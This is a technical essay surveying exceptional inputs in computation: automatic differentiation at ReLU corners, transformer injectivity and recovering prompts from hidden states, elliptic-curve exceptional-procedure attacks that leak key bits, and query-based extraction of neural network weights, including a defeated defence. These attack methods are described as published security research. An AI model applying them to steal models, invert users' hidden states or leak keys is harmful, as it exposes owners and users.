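### Weights that a computer can store

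These theorems are about real numbers, but a computer stores each weight as one of finitely many floating-point numbers. Lee, Park and Aiken (2023) point out in *On the Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Neural Networks with Machine-Representable Parameters* that the set of all storable weights has measure zero. Automatic differentiation could therefore be correct almost everywhere and still be wrong at every weight a computer can store.

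They construct a program for which this happens. In a simplified version, the program starts with x and adds, for every storable number c, the term

k·[(x − c) − ReLU(x − c) + ReLU(c − x)].

Each term is always zero, so the program computes x and its true slope is 1. But if x is storable, the term with c = x is at its corner, where automatic differentiation gives it a slope of k. The computed slope is then 1 + k, and k can be any number. Nobody would write such a program by accident, but the old theorem does not exclude it.

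Lee and colleagues replaced the theorem with results about the storable weights. They distinguish two sets of these weights. In the *incorrect set*, the network has a gradient but automatic differentiation returns something else, as with ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) at zero. In the *non-differentiable set*, the network's output has a corner and therefore no gradient. A reasonable substitute may still exist, called a *Clarke subderivative*, which is a limit of gradients at nearby points or an average of such limits. For example, ReLU(x) − ½ReLU(−x) has slope 1 to the right of zero and 1/2 to the left, so any number from 1/2 to 1 is a Clarke subderivative at zero, but automatic differentiation returns 0.

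The results depend on whether the network has *biases*. A bias here is a weight that the network adds to the input of one ReLU and uses nowhere else. Let n be the number of ReLUs and N the number of values each weight can take.

| | Every ReLU has a bias | Some layers lack biases |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect set | Empty | At most n/N of all storable settings |
| Non-differentiable set | At most n/N of all storable settings | At most n/N of all storable settings |
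| Always a Clarke subderivative? | Yes | No |

The bound n/N comes from a counting argument. With all other weights fixed, at most one of the N possible values of a ReLU's bias makes its input exactly zero, so each ReLU is at its corner for at most 1/N of the weight settings. Summing over the n ReLUs gives n/N. For a million ReLUs and 32-bit weights, the bound is about 0.02% for a single training example. It grows in proportion to the number of examples, so for 128 of them it is about 3%. With 16-bit weights, it exceeds 100% even for one example and gives no information.

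With biases, the incorrect set is empty even among real-valued weights, but in the earlier example adding biases mostly changes how we classify the error. With biases b and c, the function becomes ReLU(x + b) − ReLU(−x + c). When x, b and c are all zero, automatic differentiation still returns a slope of 0 for x. But the function now has a corner there, because changing b alone gives ReLU(b), so the point belongs to the non-differentiable set. The answer 0 is also now legitimate, because it is the true slope when b and c are slightly negative.

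Biases also make the exceptions easy to recognize. For a single training example, the network lacks a gradient exactly when some ReLU has an input of zero and automatic differentiation computes a nonzero slope for that ReLU's output. Software can check this with little extra computation, whereas the general problem is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known. Lee and colleagues could not easily extend their Clarke result to several examples at once, but *Computation of Generalized Derivatives for Abs-Smooth Functions by Backward Mode Algorithmic Differentiation* (2024) proves the result for batches when every ReLU has its own bias.

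These results leave out some common designs. Convolutional layers, which many image classifiers use, usually share one bias among many outputs, so only the weaker results apply to them. Connections that bypass a ReLU may not be covered at all.

### Training reaches the exceptions

The bound n/N counts every storable setting equally, but training does not pick settings with equal probability. To test what training does, Bertoin and colleagues trained two copies of a small network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with the same starting weights and the same sequence of examples. The only difference was that one copy used 0 for ReLU′(0) and the other used 1. According to the theorem, the two copies' weights should have stayed identical with probability one.

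The two networks stayed identical until step 65, when a ReLU received an input of exactly zero, and they differed from then on. Repeating the first run gave the same weights, so nothing else had caused the split. The split disappeared in 64-bit arithmetic.

The team drew 1,000 random settings for a network with three hidden layers of 256 ReLUs and checked each on all of MNIST. The two values of ReLU′(0) gave different gradients somewhere in the data for every setting in 16-bit arithmetic, 40% of settings in 32-bit and none in 64-bit. For 768 ReLUs and 60,000 training images, Lee and colleagues' bound on this share is only about 1% with 32-bit weights. The comparison is rough because the experiment drew weights from a narrow range, but the gap probably arises mainly because the bound assumes exact calculation. Rounding can turn a tiny sum into exactly zero, so weights near the exceptional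 set can also give different gradients.

In 32-bit arithmetic, the choice of ReLU′(0) changed the gradient for only about two batches of examples in a million, though in a typical affected batch the change was 25 times as large as the gradient itself. An image classifier trained with different values of ReLU′(0) did best with the default of 0, and values beyond about 0.1 in size lowered its accuracy. Batch normalization, a common technique that rescales values inside the network, removed the effect on accuracy. So training does reach the exceptions, but they seem to do little harm with the usual settings.

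The data can make exceptions more common too. Max-pooling, which keeps the largest of several neighbouring values, has corners where values tie for largest. *On the numerical reliability of nonsmooth autodiff* (2024) points out that areas of identical pixels, as in MNIST, produce such ties, and that floating-point arithmetic can enlarge the set where automatic differentiation fails.

Deliberately designed weights can cause much worse failures. Park, Park and Hwang (2026) prove in *Floating-Point Networks with Automatic Differentiation Can Represent Almost All Floating-Point Functions* that a floating-point network can produce almost any desired outputs while automatic differentiation returns almost any desired gradients, including zero for every input. They suggest using this to block attacks that rely on gradients. The result shows only that such networks exist, and gives no reason to expect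 ordinary training to produce one.

### Can two prompts produce the same internal state?

A language model splits a prompt into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a list of numbers for each one. The list for the last token, called the *last-token state*, determines what the model predicts next. If two prompts had the same last-token state, the model would make the same prediction for both, and nobody could tell from that state which prompt had produced it.

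In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that for almost all weights, a transformer's map from prompts to internal representations is *injective*, meaning that different prompts always give different representations. The theorem covers transformers of the kind behind most current language models, with a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length. Many people had assumed the opposite, because several operations inside a transformer lose information on their own.

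The proof begins with two different prompts, s and s′. Let h(θ) be the squared distance between their last-token states when the weights are θ. The prompts collide exactly when h(θ) = 0. A transformer combines polynomials, exponentials, divisions by numbers that are never zero, and smooth activation functions, all of which are real-analytic, so h is real-analytic too. (ReLU is not real-analytic, so the theorem excludes models that use it.) The set of weights for which the prompts collide therefore has measure zero, unless h is zero for all weights.

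One setting of the weights that separates the prompts is enough to rule that out. If the prompts differ in their last token, one can switch off the rest of the network so that the state depends only on that token and its position. If they differ earlier, one can make the last position copy information from where they differ. This step serves the same purpose as Wang's check that the hypotheses of a geometry theorem do not force the leading coefficient to be zero.

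If the starting weights come from a distribution with a density, these two prompts collide with probability zero. There are only finitely many pairs of prompts, so the probability that at least one pair collides is also zero.

Training could still break such a guarantee, because it moves the weights in a chosen direction. Suppose a model has a single weight θ, two prompts collide when θ = 0, and the loss is θ²/2. Gradient descent with step size η replaces θ with (1 − η)θ. If η = 1, every starting weight reaches 0 in one step. If η = 0.1, the weight approaches 0 but never reaches it unless it started there.

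Nikolaou and colleagues show that step sizes between 0 and 1 avoid this kind of collapse in general. Each step of gradient descent maps old weights to new ones, and the map's *Jacobian determinant* measures how much it stretches or shrinks small volumes. This determinant is another real-analytic function, and they find a point where it is not zero, so it vanishes only on a set of measure zero. Outside that set, the step cannot flatten a region with volume into a set of measure zero. If the weights had a density before the step, they therefore still have one afterwards, and the probability of a collision stays at zero after any fixed number of steps, even if an adversary chooses the order of the training examples.

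The theorem doesn't apply to every choice of weights. Nikolaou and colleagues acknowledge that one can build collisions by hand. If two tokens have exactly the same *embedding*, the list of numbers that represents a token at the start of the computation, swapping one for the other changes nothing. Someone can do this by accident, for example by adding two tokens to a vocabulary and giving both the same starting embedding.

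### Every pair of prompts, or almost every pair

The theorem has the form "for almost all weights, every pair of prompts has different states". The random draw of the weights therefore determines whether any colliding prompts exist, and if the weights are not exceptional, an attacker has none to find. A theorem of the form "for these weights, almost every pair of prompts has different states" would leave room for an attacker to search for the exceptional pairs.

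The argument about h directly proves a third statement, "for every pair of prompts, almost all weights give different states". This implies the theorem only because the number of pairs is finite. With a continuous range of inputs, the step can fail. For the function x − θ, where x is any real number, almost every θ gives a nonzero result for each x, yet for every θ the input x = θ gives zero. A proof for prompts that contain images with real-valued pixels would therefore need a further argument, and Nikolaou and colleagues leave models of images and music as an open problem.

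Nobody can confirm that the theorem's conclusion holds for a particular model by checking every pair of prompts, because there are too many. The vocabulary of Gemma 3-1B, a small model from Google, gives more than 34 billion pairs of single-token prompts, and the number of pairs grows exponentially with prompt length.

Tests on finished models can therefore support only the weaker kind of statement, about these weights and most prompts. Nikolaou and colleagues took 100,000 prompts from encyclopedia articles, web pages, code and other text, and compared all 5 billion pairs in six language models. No two states were less than 10⁻⁶ apart, the threshold for counting a collision. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two states was 0.001 in the first layer and 0.62 in the last.

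In a harder test, they took the ten prompts whose states were closest together and added every possible next token to each. They compared more than 343 billion pairs per model for GPT-2 Small and Gemma 3-1B and again found no collisions. The search was thorough near those ten prompts, but a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ prompts of 20 tokens.

Different prompts can also produce last-token states that are almost identical without colliding. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses!*, proved that these states can be arbitrarily close for certain sequences, and that the low-precision numbers common in language models make the problem worse. The model then cannot respond to the sequences differently, which leads to errors in tasks such as counting and copying. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because a distance can be very small without being zero.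 Randomly sampling ordinary text is a poor way to find such sequences.

### Recovering the prompt

If different prompts have different states, a state identifies its prompt. Nikolaou and colleagues used this to build SIPIT, an algorithm that recovers a prompt from the model's weights and the states at every position in one layer. The state at the first position depends only on the first token, so the algorithm tries tokens until one reproduces that state. It keeps that token and repeats the search at each later position. For a prompt of T tokens and a vocabulary of V tokens, this takes at most T × V attempts. The algorithm also works if the states contain errors, provided each error is less than half the smallest distance between the states that different tokens would produce at that position.

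SIPIT uses gradients to decide which tokens to try first. In a test on GPT-2 Small with 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token, in 28 seconds on average. Trying tokens in random order also worked but took more than an hour. On versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with weights rounded to 4 bits, SIPIT recovered all 50 test prompts after trying about 0.2% of the vocabulary at each position.

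The theorem implies that only one prompt matches a given last-token state, but Nikolaou and colleagues give no efficient way to find the prompt from that state alone. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), which also works from the states at every position, likewise identifies the difficulty as computing the answer efficiently.

The theorem is bad for privacy because it rules out the exceptions that would have protected users, so a company that stores these states is in effect storing what its users typed. Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, reports a program that recovered 94% of GPT-2 prompts exactly from the sequence of states. One type of random noise reduced this to zero. But of the 1,536 noise settings that Bell tested on single states, none gave moderate privacy while keeping the states even moderately useful. Later work, *Verbalizing Subliminal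 Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), extends the theorem to model outputs and sketches a proof that different prompts almost surely give different probabilities for the next token.

### What rounding does to the theorem

Lee and colleagues' objection also applies to this theorem, because the set of all weights a computer can store has measure zero. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) accepts that the proof does not cover training in floating-point arithmetic. It also does not cover capping large gradients or weights, a common way to keep training stable. He regards injectivity under these conditions as an open problem.

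Rounding the weights after training has not produced collisions so far. When Nikolaou and colleagues rounded the weights of three models to 8 or 4 bits, the smallest distance between last-token states grew by a factor of about 1.5 to 5. Rounding the states themselves is riskier. When von Strauss did this for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using a sample drawn from 100,000 texts, he found no collisions at 8 bits but 1,713 colliding pairs at 4 bits, mainly in the deeper layers. He deliberately used a crude rounding method, with one scale for each layer, so a better method might cause fewer collisions.

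He also gives a condition that rules out such collisions for a given set of prompts. Let m be the smallest distance between the prompts' states, d the number of coordinates in a state and δ the spacing of the rounded values. Rounding moves each coordinate by at most δ/2, and so the whole state by at most √d·δ/2. Two states at least m apart therefore cannot become equal if δ < m/√d. For Llama-3.1-8B, d is 4,096, so the spacing must be less than 1/64 of the smallest distance. Unlike "measure zero", one can check this condition for actual weights, though only for prompts whose states one has computed.

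No such condition can hold for all sufficiently long prompts at once. If a computer stores each of the 4,096 coordinates in 16 bits, there are at most 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible last-token states. The model has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, or nearly 2¹⁷, so there are more prompts of 3,900 tokens than there are states, and the model accepts far longer prompts. Some prompts must share a state, whatever the weights are. The result that almost all weights have no collisions therefore holds in exact arithmetic but not in 16-bit arithmetic. We can't tell from this count which prompts collide, and they may well be nonsense that nobody would type.

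## Attackers who look for exceptional inputs: elliptic curves and copied networks

Knowing that some prompts must collide doesn't help anyone find them. But researchers in two other fields have worked out how to find exceptional inputs that random testing would practically never hit. One field is elliptic-curve cryptography, which browsers use to set up encrypted connections. The other is the copying of neural networks that companies offer over the internet. The researchers looked for these inputs because each one reveals part of a secret key or of the network's weights.

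### Adding points on an elliptic curve

An *elliptic curve* consists of the points (x, y) that satisfy an equation y² = x³ + ax + b, plus one extra point O, the "point at infinity". Points on the curve can be added. To add P₁ = (x₁, y₁) and P₂ = (x₂, y₂), one draws the line through them, finds the third point where it meets the curve, and reflects that point in the horizontal axis. The line has slope λ = (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁), and the sum is

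x₃ = λ² − x₁ − x₂, y₃ = λ(x₁ − x₃) − y₁.

When x₁ = x₂, the slope formula divides by zero. If the two points are the same, the right line is the tangent, with slope (3x₁² + a)/(2y₁). If they are mirror images, the line is vertical and never meets the curve again, and the sum is O. Adding O to a point leaves the point unchanged, but the slope formula can't be used for this case either, because O has no coordinates.

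Cryptographers replace the real numbers with remainders. For example, take the curve y² = x³ + x + 1 and keep only remainders after division by 5, so that −1 is the same as 4. The curve has nine points: O, (0, 1), (0, 4), (2, 1), (2, 4), (3, 1), (3, 4), (4, 2) and (4, 3). The line through (0, 1) and (2, 1) has slope 0, so x₃ = −2 = 3 and y₃ = −1 = 4, and the sum is (3, 4). Curves used in practice work the same way but have around 10⁷⁷ points.

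A device holds a secret whole number d and computes dP, the sum of d copies of P. On a well-chosen large curve, there is no publicly known practical way to recover d from P and dP. To compute dP quickly, the device reads the binary digits of d from left to right. It starts with P for the first digit. At each later digit, it doubles the running total, then adds P if the digit is 1. The running total goes from P to 2P, 3P and 6P if d is 6 (110 in binary), and from P to 2P and 4P if d is 4 (100).

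### An error that reveals part of the key

This procedure can leak the key if the attacker chooses P. *Exceptional Procedure Attack on Elliptic Curve Cryptosystems* (Izu and Takagi, 2003) describes an attacker who sends the device a point for which a particular addition fails, then watches for an error. On the small curve above, P = (2, 1) is such a point. Doubling it gives its mirror image, (2, 4). If d is 6, the device must next add P and 2P, and the slope formula gives 2/0. If d is 4, the device skips that addition. So an error means the second binary digit of d is 1.

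Most programs put off division, which is slow, by carrying a denominator Z as a third coordinate. An exceptional addition makes Z zero, and Z stays zero until the program divides by it at the end. Returning a default value instead of an error doesn't help much, because the result is still wrong and the decryption fails. Checking that the point lies on the curve doesn't help either, because the point passes that check.

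The attack needs a suitable point and a device that uses the same d every time and accepts points from strangers. On the small curve, (2, 1) works because three copies of it add up to O. If the number of points on a curve is a huge prime, every point except O needs that many copies to add up to O, so no suitable point exists. Izu and Takagi concluded that the attack on the usual formula is infeasible on such curves, which the standards they considered recommend.

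It becomes feasible with a formula that Brier and Joye had proposed in 2002 to stop a different leak. An observer who measures a device's power consumption may be able to tell doublings from additions, because they use different formulas, and so read off the digits of d. Brier and Joye used one formula for both. Subtracting the curve equations of two points gives

(y₂ − y₁)(y₂ + y₁) = (x₂ − x₁)(x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₂² + a),

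so the slope can also be written as (x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₂² + a)/(y₁ + y₂). If the points are equal, this is the slope of the tangent. But the formula now fails whenever y₁ + y₂ = 0, and that happens for some pairs that are not mirror images. On the small curve, the usual formula adds (0, 1) and (2, 4) without trouble and gives (4, 3), while the new one gives 0/0.

To exploit this, an attacker needs a point P that forms such a pair with one of its own multiples, mP. Izu and Takagi showed that the x-coordinate of P must solve a polynomial equation of degree m² − m. They solved these equations for m from 2 to 9 on 15 standard curves and found suitable points on 11 of them, at most four for any one m. The widely used curve P-256 has four such points for m = 6 and two for m = 7. The device adds P to 6P only if d begins with 111 in binary, so an error from one of the four points reveals the first three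 binary digits of d.

A random test would essentially never find these six points, but an attacker can find them easily because the formula is public and its denominator shows exactly where it fails. The method soon becomes impractical, since each further digit of d roughly doubles m and so quadruples the degree of the equation. Izu and Takagi claimed to recover only a few bits of the key. They also noted that the attack doesn't apply to ECDSA, a common signature scheme, where the starting point is usually fixed.

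### Exceptions in the published formulas

The *Explicit-Formulas Database*, by Bernstein and Lange, is a public collection of formulas for adding points. It checks each formula automatically, but only by comparing algebraic expressions. The check therefore confirms that a formula is generically true, like the geometry theorems, but does not find the points where a denominator is zero.

In *A formula for disaster* (2021), Sedlacek, Chi-Domínguez and colleagues worked out those exceptions for 111 addition formulas and 42 related ones. First they ran the addition formulas on every pair of points on very small curves and looked for wrong answers. Because results from small curves can be misleading, they then analysed by hand when each denominator could be zero. They set aside the cases that programmers already expect, such as equal points and mirror images, and looked for *non-trivial* exceptions.

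They found two kinds of unexpected exception. The first is again the pairs with y₁ + y₂ = 0, which affect both Brier and Joye's formula and a 2007 formula where nobody had reported them. The second affects formulas that save work by ignoring y-coordinates. These compute P + Q from the x-coordinates of P, Q and P − Q, and some fail when the x-coordinate of P − Q is zero. Every other formula they analysed had only expected exceptions.

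None of the 15 cryptographic libraries they examined used an affected formula at the time, which they saw "more as happenstance than competence". But several had mishandled the expected exceptions. NSS, the library behind Mozilla's Firefox browser, had twice failed to handle equal or opposite points, and a Python library silently divided by zero.

Google's BoringSSL checked for exceptions, but the check leaked information through its running time. It tested four conditions in order and stopped at the first that failed, so the time it took depended on which conditions held. Google fixed this in 2019. A list of exceptions is therefore not enough to protect secret data, because a program that checks inputs against the list may take longer on some than on others.

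### Formulas whose exceptions cannot occur

A better repair is a *complete* formula, which gives the right sum for every pair of points that can occur. Renes, Costello and Batina, in *Complete addition formulas for prime order elliptic curves*, recall a theorem that every addition formula has exceptional pairs over the *algebraic closure*. This is a larger number system in which every polynomial equation has a solution, much as the complex numbers include a solution of x² = −1. But a device only handles points with coordinates in the smaller system, so a formula is complete if all its exceptional pairs lie outside that system.

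Renes and colleagues used a formula that Bosma and Lenstra published in 1995. It fails for P and Q only if P − Q is a point of *order two*, meaning a point other than O that gives O when doubled. Such a point has y = 0, so its x-coordinate solves x³ + ax + b = 0. On the small curve above, x³ + x + 1 takes the values 1, 3, 1, 1 and 4 for x = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. None of these is zero, so the formula has no exceptions on that curve. It also has none on any curve with an odd number of points, including all the standard curves of prime order, because a point of order two would make the number even.

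*Edwards curves* have a simpler complete formula. Their equation is x² + y² = 1 + dx²y², where d is now a constant of the curve instead of the secret key, and the sum of two points is

x₃ = (x₁y₂ + y₁x₂)/(1 + dx₁x₂y₁y₂), y₃ = (y₁y₂ − x₁x₂)/(1 − dx₁x₂y₁y₂).

The formula is complete if d is not the square of any number in the system. To see why, suppose that a denominator is zero. Then dx₁x₂y₁y₂ equals e, where e is either 1 or −1. Using both curve equations, one can show that

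(x₁ + ey₁)² = dx₁²y₁²(x₂ + y₂)².

If x₂ + y₂ is not zero, dividing by x₁²y₁²(x₂ + y₂)² shows that d is a square, which contradicts the condition. If x₂ + y₂ is zero, the same argument works with x₁ − ey₁ and x₂ − y₂. x₂ + y₂ and x₂ − y₂ can't both be zero, because then x₂ and y₂ would be zero, and e would be 0. So a condition on one constant, which the designer of the curve checks once, removes every exception.

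Edwards curves always have a point of order four, so their number of points is never prime, and the formula doesn't work for the older standard curves, which have a prime number of points. For those, Renes and colleagues measured the slowdown from using a complete formula by putting their version of the Bosma–Lenstra formula into OpenSSL, a widely used library. On P-256, the number of key exchanges in ten seconds fell from 30,158 to 21,853. Across five standard curves, the complete formula was slower by a factor of 1.34 to 1.44. They regard this as an upper limit, because they left the rest of OpenSSL unchanged and the formula does better on hardware where multiplication is much slower than addition. The formula also needs no "if" statements, so it has no check that could leak information. Even so, Sedlacek and colleagues reported in 2021 that most public libraries still did not use complete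 formulas for these curves.

Completeness guarantees that a device computes correct sums, but the device can still leak its key while doing so. Sedlacek and colleagues simulated an attack on a device that used the formula of Renes and colleagues on another standard curve, P-224. They chose points that make some intermediate value zero and assumed that the attacker can detect this from the device's power consumption. The simulated attack recovered the entire key. Its inputs are also exceptional, but they violate a property that the formula never guaranteed.

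### A neuron's weights at its switching point

Neural networks with ReLUs also have exceptional inputs, the points where a ReLU switches. These points cause the wrong slopes discussed in the previous section, and they help someone who wants to copy a network, because the slope changes abruptly there.

A ReLU network is *piecewise linear*. As long as no neuron switches on or off, its output changes at a constant rate in each direction. Consider a network with one neuron and two inputs:

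f(x₁, x₂) = 5 + 2·ReLU(3x₁ − x₂ − 6).

Suppose an attacker knows that there is one neuron but doesn't know the numbers. The attacker asks for the output at (0, 0), (1, 0), (3, 0) and (4, 0) and gets 5, 5, 11 and 17. The output is flat between the first two points and rises by 6 between the last two. The rising line, extended backwards, meets the flat one at x₁ = 2, so the neuron switches at (2, 0). One more query, at (3, 1), gives 9, so the slope in the x₂ direction is −2.

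The slopes on the active side are therefore (6, −2), twice the neuron's true weights (3, −1). The attacker can't tell whether the weights are (3, −1) with a factor of 2 outside the ReLU or (6, −2) with a factor of 1, but this doesn't matter because both give the same function. Since the neuron's input is zero at (2, 0), the constant that goes with (6, −2) must be −12. The copy 5 + ReLU(6x₁ − 2x₂ − 12) agrees with the original everywhere.

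With many neurons, the output has a slope on both sides of the switching point, so the attacker measures the change in slope. A change of (6, −2) fits both ReLU(6x₁ − 2x₂ − 12) and ReLU(−6x₁ + 2x₂ + 12), since these differ only by a linear function. The attacker therefore also has to work out which side the neuron is active on, a step called *sign recovery*. Once the attacker knows the first layer, they can calculate its outputs for any query and treat them as the inputs to the next layer.

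The neuron in the example switches along the line 3x₁ − x₂ = 6. Like the exceptional points on P-256, this line has no chance of being hit by a random query drawn from a smooth distribution, but an attacker can find it without algebra. The line divides the plane in two, so any path from one side to the other must cross it. If the slopes at two points on the path differ, the crossing lies between them, and the attacker can locate it by repeatedly halving that interval. After 40 halvings, the interval is narrower by a factor of about a trillion.

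Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues used this idea in 2019 to copy networks with one hidden layer. In 2020, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov extended it to deeper networks of the size used to recognize handwritten digits. Their sign recovery took exponential time, meaning the work multiplies with each added neuron. A 2024 method by Canales-Martínez and colleagues takes only polynomial time, and they demonstrated it on a network with 1.2 million weights, according to the review in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026).

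### When the attacker sees only the answer

These attacks need the network's exact numerical outputs, but many services return only a label such as "dog" or "cat". Labels can still reveal the switching points, because the decision boundary bends there. Suppose a classifier answers "yes" when x₂ + ReLU(x₁) is greater than 1. Its boundary is the horizontal line x₂ = 1 for negative x₁ and the sloping line x₂ = 1 − x₁ for positive x₁. An attacker who traces the boundary by querying the classifier finds a bend at (0, 1), where the neuron switches.

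At the Eurocrypt conference in 2025, Carlini and colleagues presented an answer-only attack that they said takes polynomial time. In *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) dispute this claim, which assumes that an attacker can find bends for every neuron with a reasonable number of queries. They trained 20-layer networks, with most layers 256 neurons wide, to classify handwritten digits or pictures of clothing. In the deeper layers, some neurons were on, or off, for almost every random input, and the chance of seeing the rarest state fell roughly exponentially with depth.

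If a neuron is on with probability p, two random inputs put it in different states with probability 2p(1 − p). Ito and colleagues collected a million bends and found that each neuron's share of them was roughly proportional to this probability. It is 50% for p = 1/2, but about one in 500 million for a neuron that is off only once in a billion inputs.

The attacker can ignore a neuron that is always off, since it contributes nothing, but not one that is always on. That neuron passes its input on to every later layer, so leaving it out makes the attacker's calculations there wrong. The evidence for exponential growth comes from two datasets and one kind of network, so it doesn't prove that every deep network behaves this way. But it does show that the polynomial claim depends on an assumption that can fail in trained networks.

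The same paper describes a way around the difficulty. A ReLU that is always on has no effect, so its neuron is a linear function, and attackers can work out its contribution from the switching points of neurons in the next layer. The resulting copy matches the original as long as the neurons that seemed to be always on or always off stay that way. It can differ from the original on inputs that switch one of these neurons, which were too rare for the attackers to find.

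In September 2026 the same team reported the first complete answer-only attack on trained deep networks. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, copied four networks with 784 inputs and hidden layers of 16 neurons each. They then gave the original and the copy 100,000 random inputs and counted how often the labels agreed:

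| Training data | Hidden layers | Queries | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 4 | 5.3 billion | 98.477% |
| Handwritten digits | 6 | 106 billion | 99.948% |
| Clothing | 4 | 5.3 billion | 100.000% |
| Clothing | 6 | 106 billion | 99.744% |

The attack recovered every neuron except those that were active on at most 1% of random inputs. The team reports agreement rates only for random noise, not for pictures of digits or clothes, where the missing neurons might be active more often.

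These networks have only about 14,000 weights, so the attack used hundreds of thousands of queries per weight for the smaller networks and millions for the larger ones. At a thousand queries a second, the attack would need two months to copy a network with four hidden layers and more than three years to copy one with six.

Carlini and colleagues had added a complete demonstration of their own attack shortly before. They attacked an artificial network with three hidden layers of 32 neurons. They set its weights directly, without training, and adjusted it so that each neuron was on for about half of the inputs. Ito and colleagues object that this makes the bends the attack needs much easier to find. The objection is fair, because the disputed assumption is that such bends are easy to find, and an artificial network can be built to satisfy it.

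Most attack methods also require the attacker to know the number of layers and neurons. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) sets out to remove this requirement. Precision remains a serious obstacle because rounding makes it hard to measure a small change in slope. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) notes that the polynomial-time attacks typically need 64-bit arithmetic and small, simple networks, so they do not apply to the larger image networks with 16-bit arithmetic that it studies.

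### A defence that confused one program

A company could try to train its network so that the switching points reveal less to an attacker. TraintoDefend, which Kurian and Aysu presented in 2025, adds a penalty during training that pushes pairs of neurons towards similar weights. If two neurons switch at the same point, the jump in slope mixes their weights, and the attacker can't separate them. Existing attacks failed to copy the protected networks within 48 hours.

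In November 2026, Wu, Liu and colleagues showed in *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* that neurons with similar weights don't have to switch together. ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(x − 2) have the same weight, but one switches at x = 1 and the other at x = 2. The penalty applies only to the weights, so the constants can still differ.

The existing attack had instead failed because it mixed up neurons that the defence had made similar. It measures each neuron at many switching points and has to sort the measurements by neuron. It assigned two measurements to the same neuron if enough of their weights agreed. Wu and colleagues changed this rule to compare all the available weights and the constant. With this change, the attack recovered the weights of all the first-layer neurons in six protected networks, up to scale and sign, where it had previously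 recovered none. The relative error was at most about two ten-millionths.

They tested only this step, on small networks that return full numerical outputs, and they left out defences such as limiting or monitoring queries. But TraintoDefend was supposed to block this step. The defence had left the switching points in place and only disrupted a particular program for reading them. Rounding the outputs had similarly hidden the small differences that the original attack measured, until Noman and colleagues measured over larger distances.

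### When exceptions are worthless or out of reach

Attackers exploited these exceptions because they could find them and had something to gain. If that explanation is right, attackers should not target exceptions of the same size that they can't find or have nothing to gain from. Several variations on the two cases fit this prediction.

A device can disguise its key with fresh random numbers before each calculation. The exceptional points on the curve are still just as easy to find and still cause errors, but each error only gives information about the disguised key used in that calculation. As Sedlacek and colleagues note, the attacker learns almost nothing about the real key. Likewise, an attacker doesn't need to look for switching points in a network whose weights are public, because the weights they would reveal are already available.

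The other condition, findability, must include the ability to submit the input. In ECDSA, the attacker may know an exceptional point but usually cannot make the device use it. A limit on queries can similarly keep an attacker from submitting the necessary inputs to a network, because the answer-only attack needs billions of queries.

Some exceptional inputs are out of reach because a theorem rules them out, others only because nobody has found a good way to compute them. A curve of prime order has no point like (2, 1) on the small curve. For Brier and Joye's formula, suitable points may well exist for very large m, but nobody knows how to compute them. Sedlacek and colleagues put the practical limit of the basic method at about m = 2²⁰, then extended the range of multiples they could handle, but this recovered only slightly more of the key. Researchers have overcome obstacles to copying networks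 more quickly. Sign recovery took exponential time in 2020 and polynomial time in 2024, and TraintoDefend lasted about a year.

Both cases come from published research, where a successful attack is itself a reward, so they don't show how often criminals look for such exceptions. Sedlacek and colleagues describe bugs in libraries but no thefts of keys.

Exceptional inputs can also turn up by accident. In 2018, OpenSSL's developers added one of the formulas that fail when a certain x-coordinate is zero, and it stayed in the development version for a month before they replaced it. They noticed the problem mostly by luck, because a Russian standard used starting points with the smallest possible x-coordinate. On a curve with 10⁷⁷ points, a random starting point would practically never have x = 0, but people who pick a point by hand tend to choose small numbers.

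## Networks verified in exact arithmetic and run in rounded arithmetic

Most verifiers prove their results about a network that calculates with real numbers. If the proof is correct, it covers every input in a region, so that network has no exceptions there for an attacker to find. But the deployed program rounds almost everything it computes. Whether the proof applies to the program depends on the machine that runs it, and the specification usually doesn't describe that machine.

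### Bounds on a small network

Take a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons,

h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), y = h₁ − h₂ + 0.1,

which answers "yes" when y is positive. At (0.5, 0.5), y is 0.6. Suppose we want to prove that the answer stays "yes" if each input moves by at most 0.1.

*Interval verification* computes a lower and an upper bound for each value in the network. Here 2x₁ lies between 0.8 and 1.2 and x₂ between 0.4 and 0.6, so h₁ lies between 0.2 and 0.8. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so h₂ lies between 0 and 0.2. y is therefore at least 0.2 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.1, so the answer is "yes" for every input in the region.

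The bound is loose because h₁ is smallest at (0.4, 0.6) and h₂ is largest at (0.6, 0.4), and no input can be at both points. The true minimum of y is 0.3. If the last constant were −0.1 instead of 0.1, the lower bound would be −0.1 and the method would be inconclusive, even though y would never fall below 0.1.

A *complete* verifier can, in theory, always decide whether a property holds. (This sense of "complete" is unrelated to the complete addition formulas of the previous section.) Many complete verifiers use *mixed-integer linear programming*, which gives each ReLU a variable that is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. Once these variables are fixed, the network is linear, so a solver can search their combinations for the input with the lowest y. This takes much longer than computing intervals.

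### Sums that depend on their order

A 64-bit floating-point number ("double precision") holds 53 significant binary digits. Above 2⁵³, which is about 9 × 10¹⁵, neighbouring values are at least 2 apart. The computer therefore rounds 10¹⁶ + 1 to 10¹⁶, and (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0. The same operations in a different order, (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1, give 1.

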